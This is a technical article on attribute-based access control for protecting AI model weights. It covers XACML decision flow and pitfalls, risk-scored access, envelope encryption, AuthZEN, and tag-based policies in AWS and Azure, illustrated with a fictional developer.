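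In their hierarchical version, Biswas and colleagues shorten the list by ranking the labels, so a listed pair also covers every higher-ranking user label and every lower-ranking object label. The developer then needs only one pair for each object label in use, perhaps a few hundred. Device checks remain awkward because their model has no environment conditions. The developer could add labels such as "clearance 2, Heron, healthy laptop", but it would have to keep changing people's labels as their device checks expired.

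*A Comparison of Logical-Formula and Enumerated Authorization Policy ABAC Models* (2016), by Biswas and colleagues, proves that each form can express every policy that the other can if the attributes and their possible values are finite. In an example from their slides, the formula "age over 18 and under 25" permits the same people as a list of the ages from 19 to 24. The proof doesn't cover attributes whose set of values can grow without limit, such as the names of file owners. The formula "the owner may delete the file" works for every future employee, but a list needs a new entry for each one.

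Policies written as lists are easier to review than those written as formulas. To find out who can read "level 3, Heron", an auditor searches the list for pairs that contain or cover that label. With a formula, the auditor has to find which attribute values make it true. For formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", this is in general as hard as the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so the known methods can become extremely slow as the number of attributes grows. For formulas in first-order logic, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

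Many formulas are easier to review than these worst cases. It is easy to see who passes four clauses joined by "and", and review gets harder mainly as exceptions pile up. A simple search also helps an auditor little if the list has 35 billion entries. Biswas and colleagues themselves leave open whether lists make review easier and what storing them would cost. A formula seems better for thousands of changing checkpoints, but for a handful of finished level 3 models, the security team may prefer a list it can read in full.

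### Strict rules or risk scores

In both forms, a strong attribute can't make up for a weak one. Some systems add up the evidence instead. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) is a guide to systems that don't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. It describes decisions based on the user's attributes, the device's condition and reports of current threats, with weights that the organisation may be able to set. SecurityWeek explains that NIST distinguishes criteria-based systems, which require the subject to meet set criteria, from score-based systems, which grant access once a weighted score reaches a threshold.

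Suppose the developer awards 40 points for sufficient clearance, 30 for the right projects, 20 for a healthy device and 10 for the secure network, and requires 70. A Kite researcher with clearance 2, a healthy machine and the secure network gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 and can read the Heron checkpoint. Raising the threshold to 75 keeps the researcher out, but Ana still gets in with a stale device check if she is on the secure network, because she has 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 points.

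With a threshold of 75, the score is equivalent to a strict rule that requires the clearance and project attributes, plus either a healthy device or the secure network. Few people would see that from the points assigned to each attribute. Suppose the security team later adds 15 points for recent security training, which is supposed to improve security. The Kite researcher can now have up to 85 points, enough to read Heron's weights. Adding a requirement to the strict rule could not have given the researcher access.

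Researchers from IBM and the US Department of Defense make the case for scores. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, argue that no written policy can foresee every legitimate need. Organisations respond with exceptions whose total risk nobody adds up, or they give people almost unlimited access. Cheng and colleagues also point out that people with high clearances are responsible for most leaks of classified information, so even a correct "permit" has some risk. They propose estimating it:

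risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure.

In their view, the ordinary clearance test is already a crude estimate, with a probability of 0 if the clearance is high enough and 1 if it isn't. Their model replaces the two extremes with a smooth curve. It first calculates a "temptation index" T from clearance C and level L, then converts it into a probability p:

T = a^(L − C) / (m − L) and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − t))).

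The organisation chooses a, m, k and t, where t is the temptation at which the probability reaches 50%. A separate probability covers accidental disclosure and depends on how much the person needs the information. The table leaves out accidental disclosure and uses a = 10, m = 4, k = 1 and t = 5, with each level worth ten times the one below.

| Request | T | Probability | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
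| Clearance 2 reads level 2 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 100 | 1.1 |
| Clearance 3 reads level 3 | 1 | 1.8% | 1,000 | 18 |
| Clearance 2 reads level 3 | 10 | 99.3% | 1,000 | 993 |

The system permits requests below a "soft boundary" and refuses those above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it can permit a request with precautions such as extra logging, and subtract the excess risk from the person's risk budget. Managers periodically compare what each person achieved with the risk they used. If the boundaries are 20 and 500, the system refuses Ana's request for a level 3 Heron model. If the developer sets t to 12 instead of 5, her risk falls to 119, and the system lets her read the model if she has enough risk budget left.

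A developer has little evidence for choosing between 5 and 12. Cheng and colleagues concede that the probabilities are guesses but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. Strict rules are guesses too, but a reviewer can more easily question a rule that requires clearance 3 than a value of t.

*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before any precaution takes effect. This objection is especially serious for weights, because someone who reads a checkpoint once has the whole model, and extra logging only records the theft. A risk budget can limit the total loss from secret documents, because reading one reveals only that document's contents. Risk budgets also suit queries better than weights, since each answer reveals very little. Even in IBM's prototype, programs stayed under strict rules and only human readers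 could use the flexible ones. An AI developer that followed this example would keep strict rules for training jobs and AI agents, which may make most of its access requests.

The two approaches can work together. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control* page notes that an ABAC system can use a risk value that changes over time as one more attribute. The fictional developer could add risk(s, e) ≤ 30 as a fifth clause in its reading rule. The rule would then deny Ana access if her score were above 30, but a low score would not grant access to anyone who failed another clause.

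The fifth clause is most useful if the score reflects recent behaviour. According to SecurityWeek, NIST also distinguishes systems that judge each request separately from those that consider the user's recent activity. The first kind can be faster but may miss an attack that stays within a person's normal permissions. If Ana's account requests 200 Heron checkpoints in an hour, each request passes the four original clauses. A risk value that rises with the amount she has read that day would stop her after the first few, even if she had a good reason to compare all 200. The developer therefore needs a quick way for a colleague to approve the work.

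## How a request is decided and enforced, and what XACML specifies

To enforce the four-clause rule for reading weights, software must collect the attributes, evaluate the rule and block requests that fail it. Most access systems divide this work among several components. NIST's 2014 guide and XACML, the OASIS standard language for access policies, use the same names for the main ones.

### One request from start to finish

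The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts a request and carries out the decision. For the Heron checkpoint, it is part of the storage service. The policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the policy and returns a decision. Policy information points (PIPs), such as the staff database and the model registry, supply the attribute values. The security team writes the rules at a policy administration point (PAP). XACML adds a context handler, which translates between each PEP's own format and the standard format the PDP reads.

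OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) describes the flow in 14 steps. In shortened form, Ana's request goes like this:

1. Ana's program asks the storage service for the checkpoint. The enforcement point holds the request.
2. The enforcement point sends the context handler what it knows: Ana's account, her laptop's identifier, the file's hash and the operation "read".
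3. The context handler rewrites this in XACML's form and passes it to the decision point.
4. The decision point needs more facts, so the context handler gets them from the information points: Ana's clearance and projects, the checkpoint's level and projects, and the state of the laptop and network.
5. The decision point evaluates the rule. Ana has clearance 2 and works on Heron, and her laptop passed a check four minutes ago, so the result is Permit, with an instruction to log the read.
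6. The context handler translates the answer. The enforcement point writes the log entry and releases the file.

The decision point works only with the checkpoint's attributes, so the weights never pass through it.

A developer could build the rule directly into the storage service and skip the other components. OASIS argues against this because when each service has its own settings, changing a policy is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can see the whole policy in one place. With a shared decision point, the security team changes the rule once and the change applies to every service, but every service then depends on that decision point being available and correct.

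The enforcement point must also be trustworthy, because it can supply attributes itself. If its request includes the current time, XACML requires the context handler to use that value. An enforcement point on Ana's laptop could report whatever time she chose, so the developer should run enforcement points on its own servers. A policy can also name the issuer from which it accepts an attribute. If it names none, it accepts a matching value from any source. A rule that accepts clearances only from the security team would not accept a "clearance 3" from the project database.

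An attacker on the network between the components might gain access without false attributes by changing "Deny" to "Permit" in transit. XACML has no built-in protection for these messages. OASIS recommends safeguards against altered and replayed messages, and warns that certificates alone are insufficient because they prove only who sent a message. The recipient must also check that the sender has the authority to send it.

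### What an XACML policy contains

OASIS approved XACML 3.0 in January 2013 and published corrections in July 2017. The smallest unit of the language is a rule, which has an effect of either Permit or Deny. A rule can also have a target, which identifies the requests it applies to, and a condition, which tests those requests in more detail. A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm, which turns their results into one. A policy set groups policies in the same way, so the company's policy and Heron's stricter policy can belong to one set.

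In simplified notation, the policy for reading weights looks like this:

```
Policy: read-raw-weights
  Target:     action = "read" and resource type = "weights"
  Combining:  deny-overrides

  Rule: qualified-reader
    Effect:     Permit
    Condition:  only(subject.clearance) >= only(resource.level)
           and  subset(resource.projects, subject.projects)
           and  only(device.compliant) = true
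           and  only(device.minutes_since_check) <= 15
           and  (only(resource.level) < 3 or only(network.secure) = true)

  Obligation on Permit:  log(subject.id, resource.id, time)
```

Real XACML is much longer. The first example in the specification, a policy that tests only the domain of a user's email address, takes 39 lines of XML. If an AI agent makes the request on Ana's behalf, XACML allows the agent and Ana to be listed as two subjects in different capacities, so the condition can test both clearances.

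The decision point returns one of four results:

- **Permit** or **Deny**, when the rules lead to a definite answer.
- **NotApplicable**, when no policy or rule applies to the request.
- **Indeterminate**, when an error or a missing value prevents a decision.

If Ana had clearance 1, this policy would return NotApplicable, because its only rule grants access and would not apply to her. Whether she gets access then depends on the type of enforcement point. XACML defines a deny-biased type, which allows access only if the decision is Permit, and a permit-biased type, which refuses access only if the decision is Deny. It does not define how the basic type responds to NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

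A permit-biased enforcement point would be dangerous for weights. It would give Ana the checkpoint in this example, and even a spelling difference could open a file. If the registry starts to describe some files as "model-weights", the policy's target no longer matches them, so the result is NotApplicable and anyone can read them. OASIS strongly recommends adding a policy that returns Deny when nothing else applies. It also says that an enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit Permit, which conflicts with the permit-biased type defined in the same document. A developer should therefore write "deny-biased" into its own requirements and not assume that a product is deny-biased because it conforms to XACML.

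### Obligations and advice

The last line of the policy is an obligation, an action that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. If the enforcement point can't interpret or fulfil the obligation, it must not act on the Permit, so nobody can read the weights while the logging service is down. Advice is similar, but the enforcement point may ignore it. It suits messages such as "Tell Ana that her clearance expires in ten days".

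XACML 3.0 doesn't define any standard obligations, so policy writers and enforcement point developers have to agree on what an obligation such as "log" means. They also have to decide what happens when a detail is missing. Suppose the log entry should include the employee responsible for a training job, but the job has none on record. If the policy marks that attribute as required, the decision becomes Indeterminate. If the attribute is optional, the enforcement point can release the weights and log the read without a name.

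A logging obligation belongs on the whole policy, because the decision point may not return one attached to a single rule. Under some combining algorithms, it stops at the first rule that returns Permit and doesn't return the obligations of rules it hasn't evaluated. When a Deny carries an obligation, a literal reading of the specification has a basic enforcement point enforce the Deny only if it can fulfil the obligation. A permit-biased one does the same and allows access in every other case. If the obligation is to send an alarm and the enforcement point can't send it, a refused request might then be allowed. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access either way.

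### When two rules conflict

Suppose the security team wants one device rule to cover reading, copying and loading, so it takes the device test out of the permit rule. Reading now depends on two rules:

- The reader rule permits access if the level and project clauses hold.
- The device rule denies access if the laptop's state is "unhealthy".

Ana's laptop reports malware, and the device service sets its state to "unhealthy". The reader rule returns Permit and the device rule returns Deny, so the combining algorithm resolves the conflict.

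| Algorithm | Procedure | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | A single Deny decides | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | A single Permit decides | Permit |
| First-applicable, device rule listed first | The first rule that applies decides | Deny |
| First-applicable, reader rule listed first | The first rule that applies decides | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any rule permits, otherwise Deny | Permit |

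Deny-overrides is the natural choice for weights because a Deny stands no matter how many permit rules other people add. Permit-overrides makes more sense where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong permission, as with a patient's records in an emergency. First-applicable depends on the order of the rules, so an engineer who reorders them can accidentally change who may read the weights. Deny-unless-permit is less cautious than its name suggests, because one Permit outweighs any number of Denies. Its advantage is that it never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

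### When the device's state is missing

The device rule has a worse problem than the conflict. If the reporting program on Ana's laptop crashes and the information point has no state for the laptop, the result depends on details that a reviewer can easily overlook.

Looking up an attribute in XACML returns a "bag", a collection that may hold no values, one or several. If the attribute is missing, the lookup returns an empty bag when its MustBePresent flag is false and Indeterminate when the flag is true. The function one-and-only (shortened to "only" in the policy above) takes a bag and returns its single value. If the bag is empty or has more than one value, the function returns Indeterminate, regardless of how MustBePresent is set.

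| Test of the laptop's state | State missing, flag false | State missing, flag true |
|---|---|---|
| Deny if the bag contains "unhealthy" | False, so the rule doesn't apply | Indeterminate |
| Deny if the bag doesn't contain "healthy" | True, so Deny | Indeterminate |
| Deny if one-and-only(state) = "unhealthy" | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Permit if every value in the bag is "healthy" | True, so Permit | Indeterminate |

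With the flag set to false, the test in the top row lets the request through. An empty bag doesn't contain "unhealthy", so the device rule returns NotApplicable. The reader rule still returns Permit. Deny-overrides finds no Deny, so the storage service sends the weights to a laptop whose condition is unknown. An infected laptop could get access the same way if the malware stopped the reporting program. The specification's first example sets the flag to false, and an engineer could easily copy that setting.

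OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules like this where possible. Its example is a policy that permits access unless the subject is a credit risk. Someone who is a credit risk may get access if the server with the credit records is down or if they have hidden their record.

A permit rule can fail in the same way, as the bottom row of the table shows. Suppose three security programs on each laptop report separately, and the rule requires every report to be "healthy". If none of them sends a report, the test passes because there is no unhealthy report. The subset test also passes when a label's project list is empty, so the lookup of resource.projects needs its flag set to true. A file that belongs to no project then needs an explicit value, such as a company-wide project that includes every employee.

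Setting the flag to true makes the device rule return Indeterminate, but the outcome still depends on how the policy combines its rules. XACML records that the device rule could have produced a Deny. Deny-overrides combines that with the reader's Permit and returns Indeterminate, so a deny-biased enforcement point refuses the request. Permit-overrides would ignore the error and return Permit. Permit-unless-deny would also return Permit, because an error isn't a Deny.

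One remedy is to put the deny-overrides policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit and contains nothing else. The outer set turns Indeterminate and NotApplicable into Deny, so the result no longer depends on the type of enforcement point. But if anyone adds a second policy to the outer set, a Permit from it overrides any Deny from the first.

A simpler remedy is to put the device test back in the permit rule, where, with one-and-only, a missing value can block a Permit but can't create one. Deny rules are safer for facts that the developer always supplies, such as the company-wide threat level.

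The one-and-only function also guards against labels with more than one level, which CycloneDX allows. It returns Indeterminate for such a label, whereas a test that any single value can satisfy would admit a reader cleared only for the lower level.

Refusing every request with a missing value sometimes blocks legitimate work. XACML allows the decision point to name the missing attribute, so the enforcement point can have Ana's laptop checked again and resubmit the request. The decision point may also withhold the name for security reasons. Policy authors can look for these faults in advance with tools such as the University of Florence's FACPL, which is on OASIS's list of XACML software and analyses how missing or additional attributes could lead to unexpected decisions.

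### Enforcement points on the path to the weights

The access policy cannot control requests that bypass the enforcement points. For example, if an engineer connects a training cluster directly to the storage disks because the normal route is slow, everyone with an account on that cluster may be able to read the checkpoints, whatever their clearance. Guarding four of five routes provides much less than 80% of the protection, because a thief can use the fifth. Unguarded routes also leave no entries in the access log, so an investigator may wrongly conclude that nobody read the file.

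The fictional developer puts enforcement points at four places between a request and a running model.

| Place | What it can refuse | What someone gains by bypassing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | The file's location and details | Little, if the later points work |
| Object store | The stored bytes | An encrypted file |
| Key service | The key that decrypts the file | Readable weights, if the person also has the file |
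| Loading program | Starting the model, or writing the weights elsewhere | Weights that are already decrypted |

The registry can hide what exists, but it can't protect the files themselves, because someone may remember a file's location or find it in an old script. The object store is the main place where access is enforced, usually by the provider's own access system in a public cloud. But that system doesn't control backups, failed disks sent for repair, copies on old servers, or administrators who can read the disks directly. Encryption protects the data in these cases, provided that the keys are stored elsewhere.

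### Keys as a second gate

Storage systems commonly use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. For the Heron checkpoint, it works as follows:

1. The training job obtains a new random key, the data key, and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. The key service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its protected hardware. The job stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and erases the readable one.
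3. When a program needs the checkpoint, it gets the encrypted file from the object store and sends the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service acts as an enforcement point. It sends its own request to the decision point and decrypts the data key only after a Permit.
5. The program uses the data key to decrypt the weights in memory.

A thief now has to get past both the object store and the key service. Both rely on the same decision point, so if the checkpoint has the wrong label or the rule is wrong, both will let the thief in. The chance of gaps in both is therefore higher than the 0.01% it would be if each had an independent 1% chance of a gap that the thief could use. The key service helps mainly against people who go around the object store. It could also give some protection against wrong decisions if it had a short, fixed list of approved loading programs and refused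 all others, even after a Permit.

The key service also gives the developer some control over copies. Suppose a colleague of Ana's downloaded the encrypted checkpoint while it was at level 1 but never received the data key. If the security team raises the checkpoint to level 2, the key service applies the new level when the colleague asks for the key. If the colleague had already received and kept the key, raising the level would not stop them from opening their copy. The developer can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key, but the old key still opens the old copy. It is safer to release data keys only to loading programs on attested servers, so that people never hold them.

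Each checkpoint should have its own data key. If a whole training run shared one key, anyone allowed to read a single early checkpoint could decrypt all the others. Destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. This is convenient for retiring a model, but an insider could also use it to destroy one quickly, so deleting a key should require the same second approval as deleting the last copy of the file.

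### Weights in memory and outside the company

A program must decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model. After that, the key service can no longer protect them, and their protection depends on the server. Someone with full control of an ordinary server can copy its memory. Some recent processors and AI chips can encrypt memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The approved program still has access to the decrypted weights, so a flaw in it can expose them.

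The developer can make theft from memory harder by turning off debugging tools and crash dumps on these servers and by limiting how much data may leave them. At 1 megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte checkpoint takes nearly 12 days, or about three days if the weights are stored at a quarter of their size. The limit has to apply to the whole cluster, because 1,000 servers that are each allowed 1 megabyte a second can together send the full checkpoint in about 17 minutes.

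The decision flow in XACML ends when the enforcement point grants access. If Ana downloads the raw weights to her laptop, an obligation to delete them after a week works only if software on the laptop carries it out. If she copies the decrypted file to a machine outside the company, no enforcement point controls who uses it. The developer might still be able to prove where the weights came from or take legal action, but it can't withdraw access.

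This is a reason to grant the "read raw weights" operation to very few people, even among those who meet all four clauses. Most researchers can instead send their code to a server that holds the weights and get back only the results. That server needs an enforcement point on its output, since a researcher's code could write the weights into the results.

### XACML's present state

XACML's influence is easier to see than its use. NIST's guide and newer standards share its division into enforcement and decision points. OASIS's committee page lists 18 software projects connected with XACML but gives no user figures. The list looks old because it describes five of the projects as beta versions and includes one with a scheduled start of September 2009. One sign of specialised use is GeoXACML 3.0, an extension from OGC, a standards body for map and location data. It lets policies test where something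 is on a map.

XACML 4.0 has been in preparation for several years, and the OASIS draft dated September 2024 simplifies the language. It merges policies and policy sets into one construct, removes targets from rules, and combines the separate lists of rule-combining and policy-combining algorithms into one. Obligations and advice become two kinds of "notice". Policy authors can use short names in place of the long identifiers that make XACML 3.0 hard to read.

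In February 2026 the committee published OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which keeps XACML's model but isn't tied to XML. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is now the XML form of that language, and OASIS's *ACAL v1.0 JSON Representation Profile (JACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is the form in JSON, a simpler data format that most web software uses. All three were committee drafts on their way to public review. According to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026), the committee had three voting members. A developer that wants a settled standard should therefore use XACML 3.0, and one starting from scratch has some reason to hesitate over both version 3.0 and the new drafts.

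Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a graph-based alternative to XACML that Booth and colleagues consider suitable for AI agents. A 2016 NIST comparison of the two standards explains that XACML expresses policy as logical formulas, while NGAC stores it as links among users, attributes and objects. An auditor can follow these links to list everyone who can reach the Heron checkpoint, which is much harder to do with formulas. XACML's advantage for the four-clause rule is that its conditions can directly compare numbers, such as the minutes since a device check.

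### AuthZEN

A developer can also standardise the messages between the components and leave the policy language open. OpenID AuthZEN takes this approach. In *Authorization API 1.0* (2026), Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale define how an enforcement point sends a request to a decision point and what it gets back. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the final version by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to Jordan's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). Ana's request could look like this:

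```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "ana",
                "properties": { "device_id": "laptop-17" } },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "checkpoint", "id": "heron-0412" }
}
```

The answer can be as short as `{ "decision": true }`. A successful evaluation returns only true or false, and if one request in a batch causes an error, its decision defaults to false. The enforcement point therefore doesn't have to interpret NotApplicable or Indeterminate. However, a badly written deny rule in the policy can still result in a clear but wrong "true".

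Obligations are weaker in AuthZEN than in XACML. The decision point can attach them to its answer, but the specification leaves their format and meaning to each implementer. An enforcement point that doesn't understand an obligation may deny access under AuthZEN, but must deny it under XACML. A storage service from another supplier could therefore conform to AuthZEN and still release the weights without logging the read as instructed. The developer should test whether the service follows such instructions before buying it, or have the decision point write the log as well.

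Two features suit large models. An enforcement point can put several requests in one message, so a program that needs a checkpoint split into 64 shards can ask about all of them together and have the decision point stop at the first refusal. Search functions can list the subjects who may perform an action on a resource. An auditor could use them to find everyone who can read the Heron checkpoint, though a complicated formula may slow the search.

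Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision systems rely on the enforcement point to send all the relevant attributes. For weights, that would give the storage service too much influence over the decision. The developer can instead have its decision point accept only identifiers from outside and look up Ana's clearance and the checkpoint's label itself.

Developers can adopt AuthZEN without giving up XACML. Axiomatics, which sells authorization software and employs one of the API's editors, says the new interface maps directly onto XACML's existing web interface. An XACML engine can therefore answer AuthZEN requests, and the developer can replace the engine later without rebuilding every enforcement point. Logius, the Dutch government's digital services agency, has already adapted a late draft of the API into a Dutch profile.

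Other groups are building on the interface. *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (IETF, 2026), a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies AuthZEN decisions when a server issues an access token. This would add a check before an AI agent receives a token for the checkpoint store, on top of the check when it uses the token. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to ask for access after a refusal. If Ana needs a Kite file for a joint project, the refusal could include a notice that she may apply, and her program would send the application to an approver. Even after Kite's project lead had agreed, the decision point would evaluate her request again and refuse it if her laptop were infected.

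## Tag-based policies in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

A developer that keeps its weights in a public cloud can use the provider's enforcement and decision points instead of building its own. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each have a system that controls access to storage and can test tags, the key-value pairs that customers attach to identities and resources. None can express the fictional developer's four-clause rule for reading weights exactly as written, so each needs its own workarounds.

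### AWS: three kinds of tag and a late arrival

AWS policies can check three kinds of tag. A principal tag describes the requester, for example clearance = 2 on the account role that Ana uses. A resource tag describes the thing requested, such as level = 2 on a storage container. A request tag is one the requester is trying to attach, so a policy can block someone from creating a container with level = 0.

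Amazon S3, AWS's main storage service, keeps files ("objects") in containers called buckets. For most of S3's history, access policies could not check a bucket's tags. AWS added this ability for directory buckets, a high-performance type, in July 2025 (AWS, *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports tags for cost allocation*, 2025). General purpose buckets, which most customers use, gained it on November 21 (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control*, 2025).

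ABAC is off by default for S3 general purpose buckets, and an administrator must enable it on each bucket. AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets* tells customers to audit their policies first. Suppose an engineer wrote a policy years ago allowing every action on any resource with the tag project = heron. The engineer intended it for virtual machines, and S3 ignored the tag. Once ABAC is on, the same policy lets its holders read and delete everything in buckets with that tag. The audit has to find every policy that tests a tag already present on a bucket and check that the policy's author would want it to apply there.

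The audit should also look for labelling scripts that use the older commands for tagging buckets. Enabling ABAC disables those commands, so the scripts will fail, and a bucket that should have gone up to level 3 may stay at level 2. The audit should also check whether existing tags were added for accounting. Using the same tags for costs and access is a hazard for weights, because a finance analyst who corrects a billing tag could change who can read a model. AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* presents this shared use as a convenience. The fictional developer uses separate tag keys for access, which the finance team has no permission to change.

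S3 access points and individual objects can also have tags. An access point is a named endpoint for a bucket, with its own policy and tags, so a level 3 bucket could have an access point tagged level 1. According to AWS's *Using tags with S3 general purpose buckets*, the condition key `s3:BucketTag` refers only to the bucket's tags, which makes it the safer choice for checking the bucket's label.

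Object tags are older than bucket ABAC and have their own condition key. They let two checkpoints in one bucket have different labels, but they mostly protect against unauthorized reads. Virtuozzo's *Object tags in bucket policies*, which documents a storage product with an S3-style interface, says a policy can test an object's existing tags when someone reads the object but not when someone overwrites or deletes it. AWS has the same limit. The fictional developer therefore uses one bucket for each label, although relabelling a checkpoint then means copying it to another bucket and deleting the original.

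### The reading rule as an AWS policy

This policy covers a researcher with clearance 2:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "Clearance2Reader",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalTag/clearance": "2",
        "s3:BucketTag/level": ["0", "1", "2"],
        "s3:BucketTag/project": "${aws:PrincipalTag/project}"
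      }
    }
  }]
}
```

All three tests must pass, but a test that lists several values passes if any of them matches. The last test uses the requester's own project as the value to match, so one line works for Heron, Kite and any later project.

AWS has a "less than or equals" operator for numbers, but AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* states that numeric operators don't accept variables. A policy can therefore check whether a resource's level is at most 2, but not whether it is at most the user's clearance. The developer has to list the permitted levels for each clearance instead. With four levels, this takes four statements containing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 pairs of clearance and level, which is manageable.

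Level 3 needs a fifth statement because of the network clause. The `aws:SourceVpc` key can test this clause because it identifies the private network a request comes from. Testing the requester's internet address would wrongly reject a training job on the secure research network, because AWS omits that address when a request arrives through a private connection from the customer's own cloud network.

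The project clause works only while everyone has one project. A tag has a single value, so Ana's project tag can't be both Heron and Kite, and neither can the tag on a bucket for the derived "level 3, Heron and Kite" model. The developer can give each project its own tag (heron = yes, kite = no) and add a statement per project that denies access when the bucket has the tag and the requester doesn't. But 20 projects need 20 statements, and each new project requires a policy change, which ABAC was supposed to avoid. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI, supports group conditions in its bucket policies. These accept a list of groups for each requester, so they better suit people with several projects.

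### Session tags and the missing device test

S3 has no condition for the health of a laptop. The nearest substitute is a session tag, which AWS attaches to a temporary login. When Ana signs in, her company's identity provider (the service that checks employees' logins) could check her laptop and send device = compliant along with proof of her identity. It can also send her clearance and project, so those values come from the company's current records instead of a copy in AWS that somebody has to maintain.

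An AWS session can be as short as 15 minutes. If the developer chooses that length, the device result is never much more than 15 minutes old, which roughly reproduces the third clause of the reading rule. As with cached attributes, a withdrawn clearance keeps working until the session ends or an administrator revokes it, because the tags stay fixed for the whole session.

Session tags can also give a requester too much access, because they override tags of the same name on the role. If Ana can choose her own session tags, she can replace her role's clearance of 2 with a 3. The permission `sts:TagSession` controls who may pass tags, and conditions on it can limit the values. A sample policy from AWS restricts the department tag to two values but allows any value for the project tag. This is harmless if the project tag is only used in billing reports, but in a policy for weights it would let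 users assign themselves to any project.

When an AI agent uses Ana's session to take on a second role, AWS drops her session tags by default. If Ana has clearance 2 and the second role has clearance 3, the agent now has clearance 3 while working for her, which is the confused deputy problem again. The developer can mark a tag as transitive so that it persists into the next role and replaces the value there. But it replaces that value even when the existing one is lower, so if a researcher with clearance 3 uses an agent limited to 2, a transitive clearance tag raises the agent to 3. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate tag for the agent's own limit and a policy that checks both tags.

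### When a tag is absent

The effect of a missing tag depends on the operator, much as the effect of a missing attribute does in XACML. The table follows AWS's documentation of its operators.

| Statement | Result of the test if the tag is missing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow if level equals 1 | False | This statement gives no access |
| Deny if level equals 3 | False | The denial doesn't apply |
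| Deny if level doesn't equal 1 | True | The denial applies |
| Allow if all values match the list ("ForAllValues") | True | Access |
| Allow if level equals 1, with the suffix "IfExists" | True | Access |

The second row matters most because a rule that denies access to level 3 files looks strict to a reviewer but lets an untagged level 3 file through. Bucket tags also count as missing while ABAC is off, so anyone who can switch ABAC off can disable that rule without changing any tags. The `Null` operator tests whether a tag exists, and a statement that denies access to any bucket without a level closes the gap.

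A policy can also fail when the requester is missing a tag. AWS warns that a variable it can't resolve might make the entire statement invalid. If Ana has no project tag, an invalid Allow statement only locks her out, but an invalid Deny statement could stop protecting the file.

A misspelled tag can have the same effect as a missing one. Tag values are case-sensitive in an ordinary equality test, so "heron" doesn't match "Heron". Tag keys are not case-sensitive, but AWS notes that some services let a customer create two keys that differ only in case. The fictional developer uses only lower case in its tags and rejects anything else at creation.

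### Azure: conditions on roles

Azure starts from roles. An administrator assigns Ana a role such as Storage Blob Data Reader ("blob" is Azure's word for a stored object) and can add a condition that the system checks at each request. The condition can use four sources of attributes:

- the principal, through custom security attributes that the company defines in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID;
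- the resource, including its container, its path and its blob index tags;
- the request, such as the tags that someone is trying to write;
- the environment, which covers the network and the time.

The index tags are the closest equivalent of a sensitivity label, because every blob can have its own. Azure also lets customers store free-form metadata on a blob, but role conditions can't test it, so a label has to be in the index tags to have any effect. In simplified notation, the level and project clauses look like this:

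```
Role:       Storage Blob Data Reader
Condition:  @Resource[tag: level]    is one of  @Principal[readable_levels]
       and  @Resource[tag: project]  is one of  @Principal[projects]
```

Azure stores tag values as text, so a condition can't compare them by order either. But a custom security attribute can hold several values, so Ana's record can list levels 0, 1 and 2. The same condition then works for every clearance, because the levels are listed in the personnel record instead of the policy. An index tag still has one value, so the joint model needs its own project name, such as "heron-kite", which goes into the records of people who belong to both projects.

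Microsoft lists four environment attributes: whether the request uses a private link, which private endpoint it uses, which subnet it comes from, and the current time. None of them covers device posture. A company can use a separate Entra feature to require a healthy device at sign-in, but the result isn't available to the storage condition, so the condition can't require a more recent check for level 3 than for level 1.

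Blob index tags don't work in Azure storage accounts with a hierarchical namespace, an option that provides real folders and is therefore attractive for large training datasets. Microsoft tells customers not to write conditions that use index tags in these accounts. A developer can test the container name or file path instead, which makes the folder act as the label. Anyone who can rename a file can then move it out of a restricted folder, so the developer has to control renaming as carefully as relabelling.

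Even where tags work, they don't follow the data reliably. Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage* explains that Azure doesn't copy tags with a blob by default, and that snapshots and older versions keep the tags they had. Suppose the security team raises the Heron checkpoint from level 1 to level 2. Last week's snapshot is still tagged level 1, nobody can change its tags, and a colleague with clearance 1 can still read it. A search for blobs tagged level 1 won't find the snapshot, because it covers only current blobs. The team has to find the snapshot some other way and delete it.

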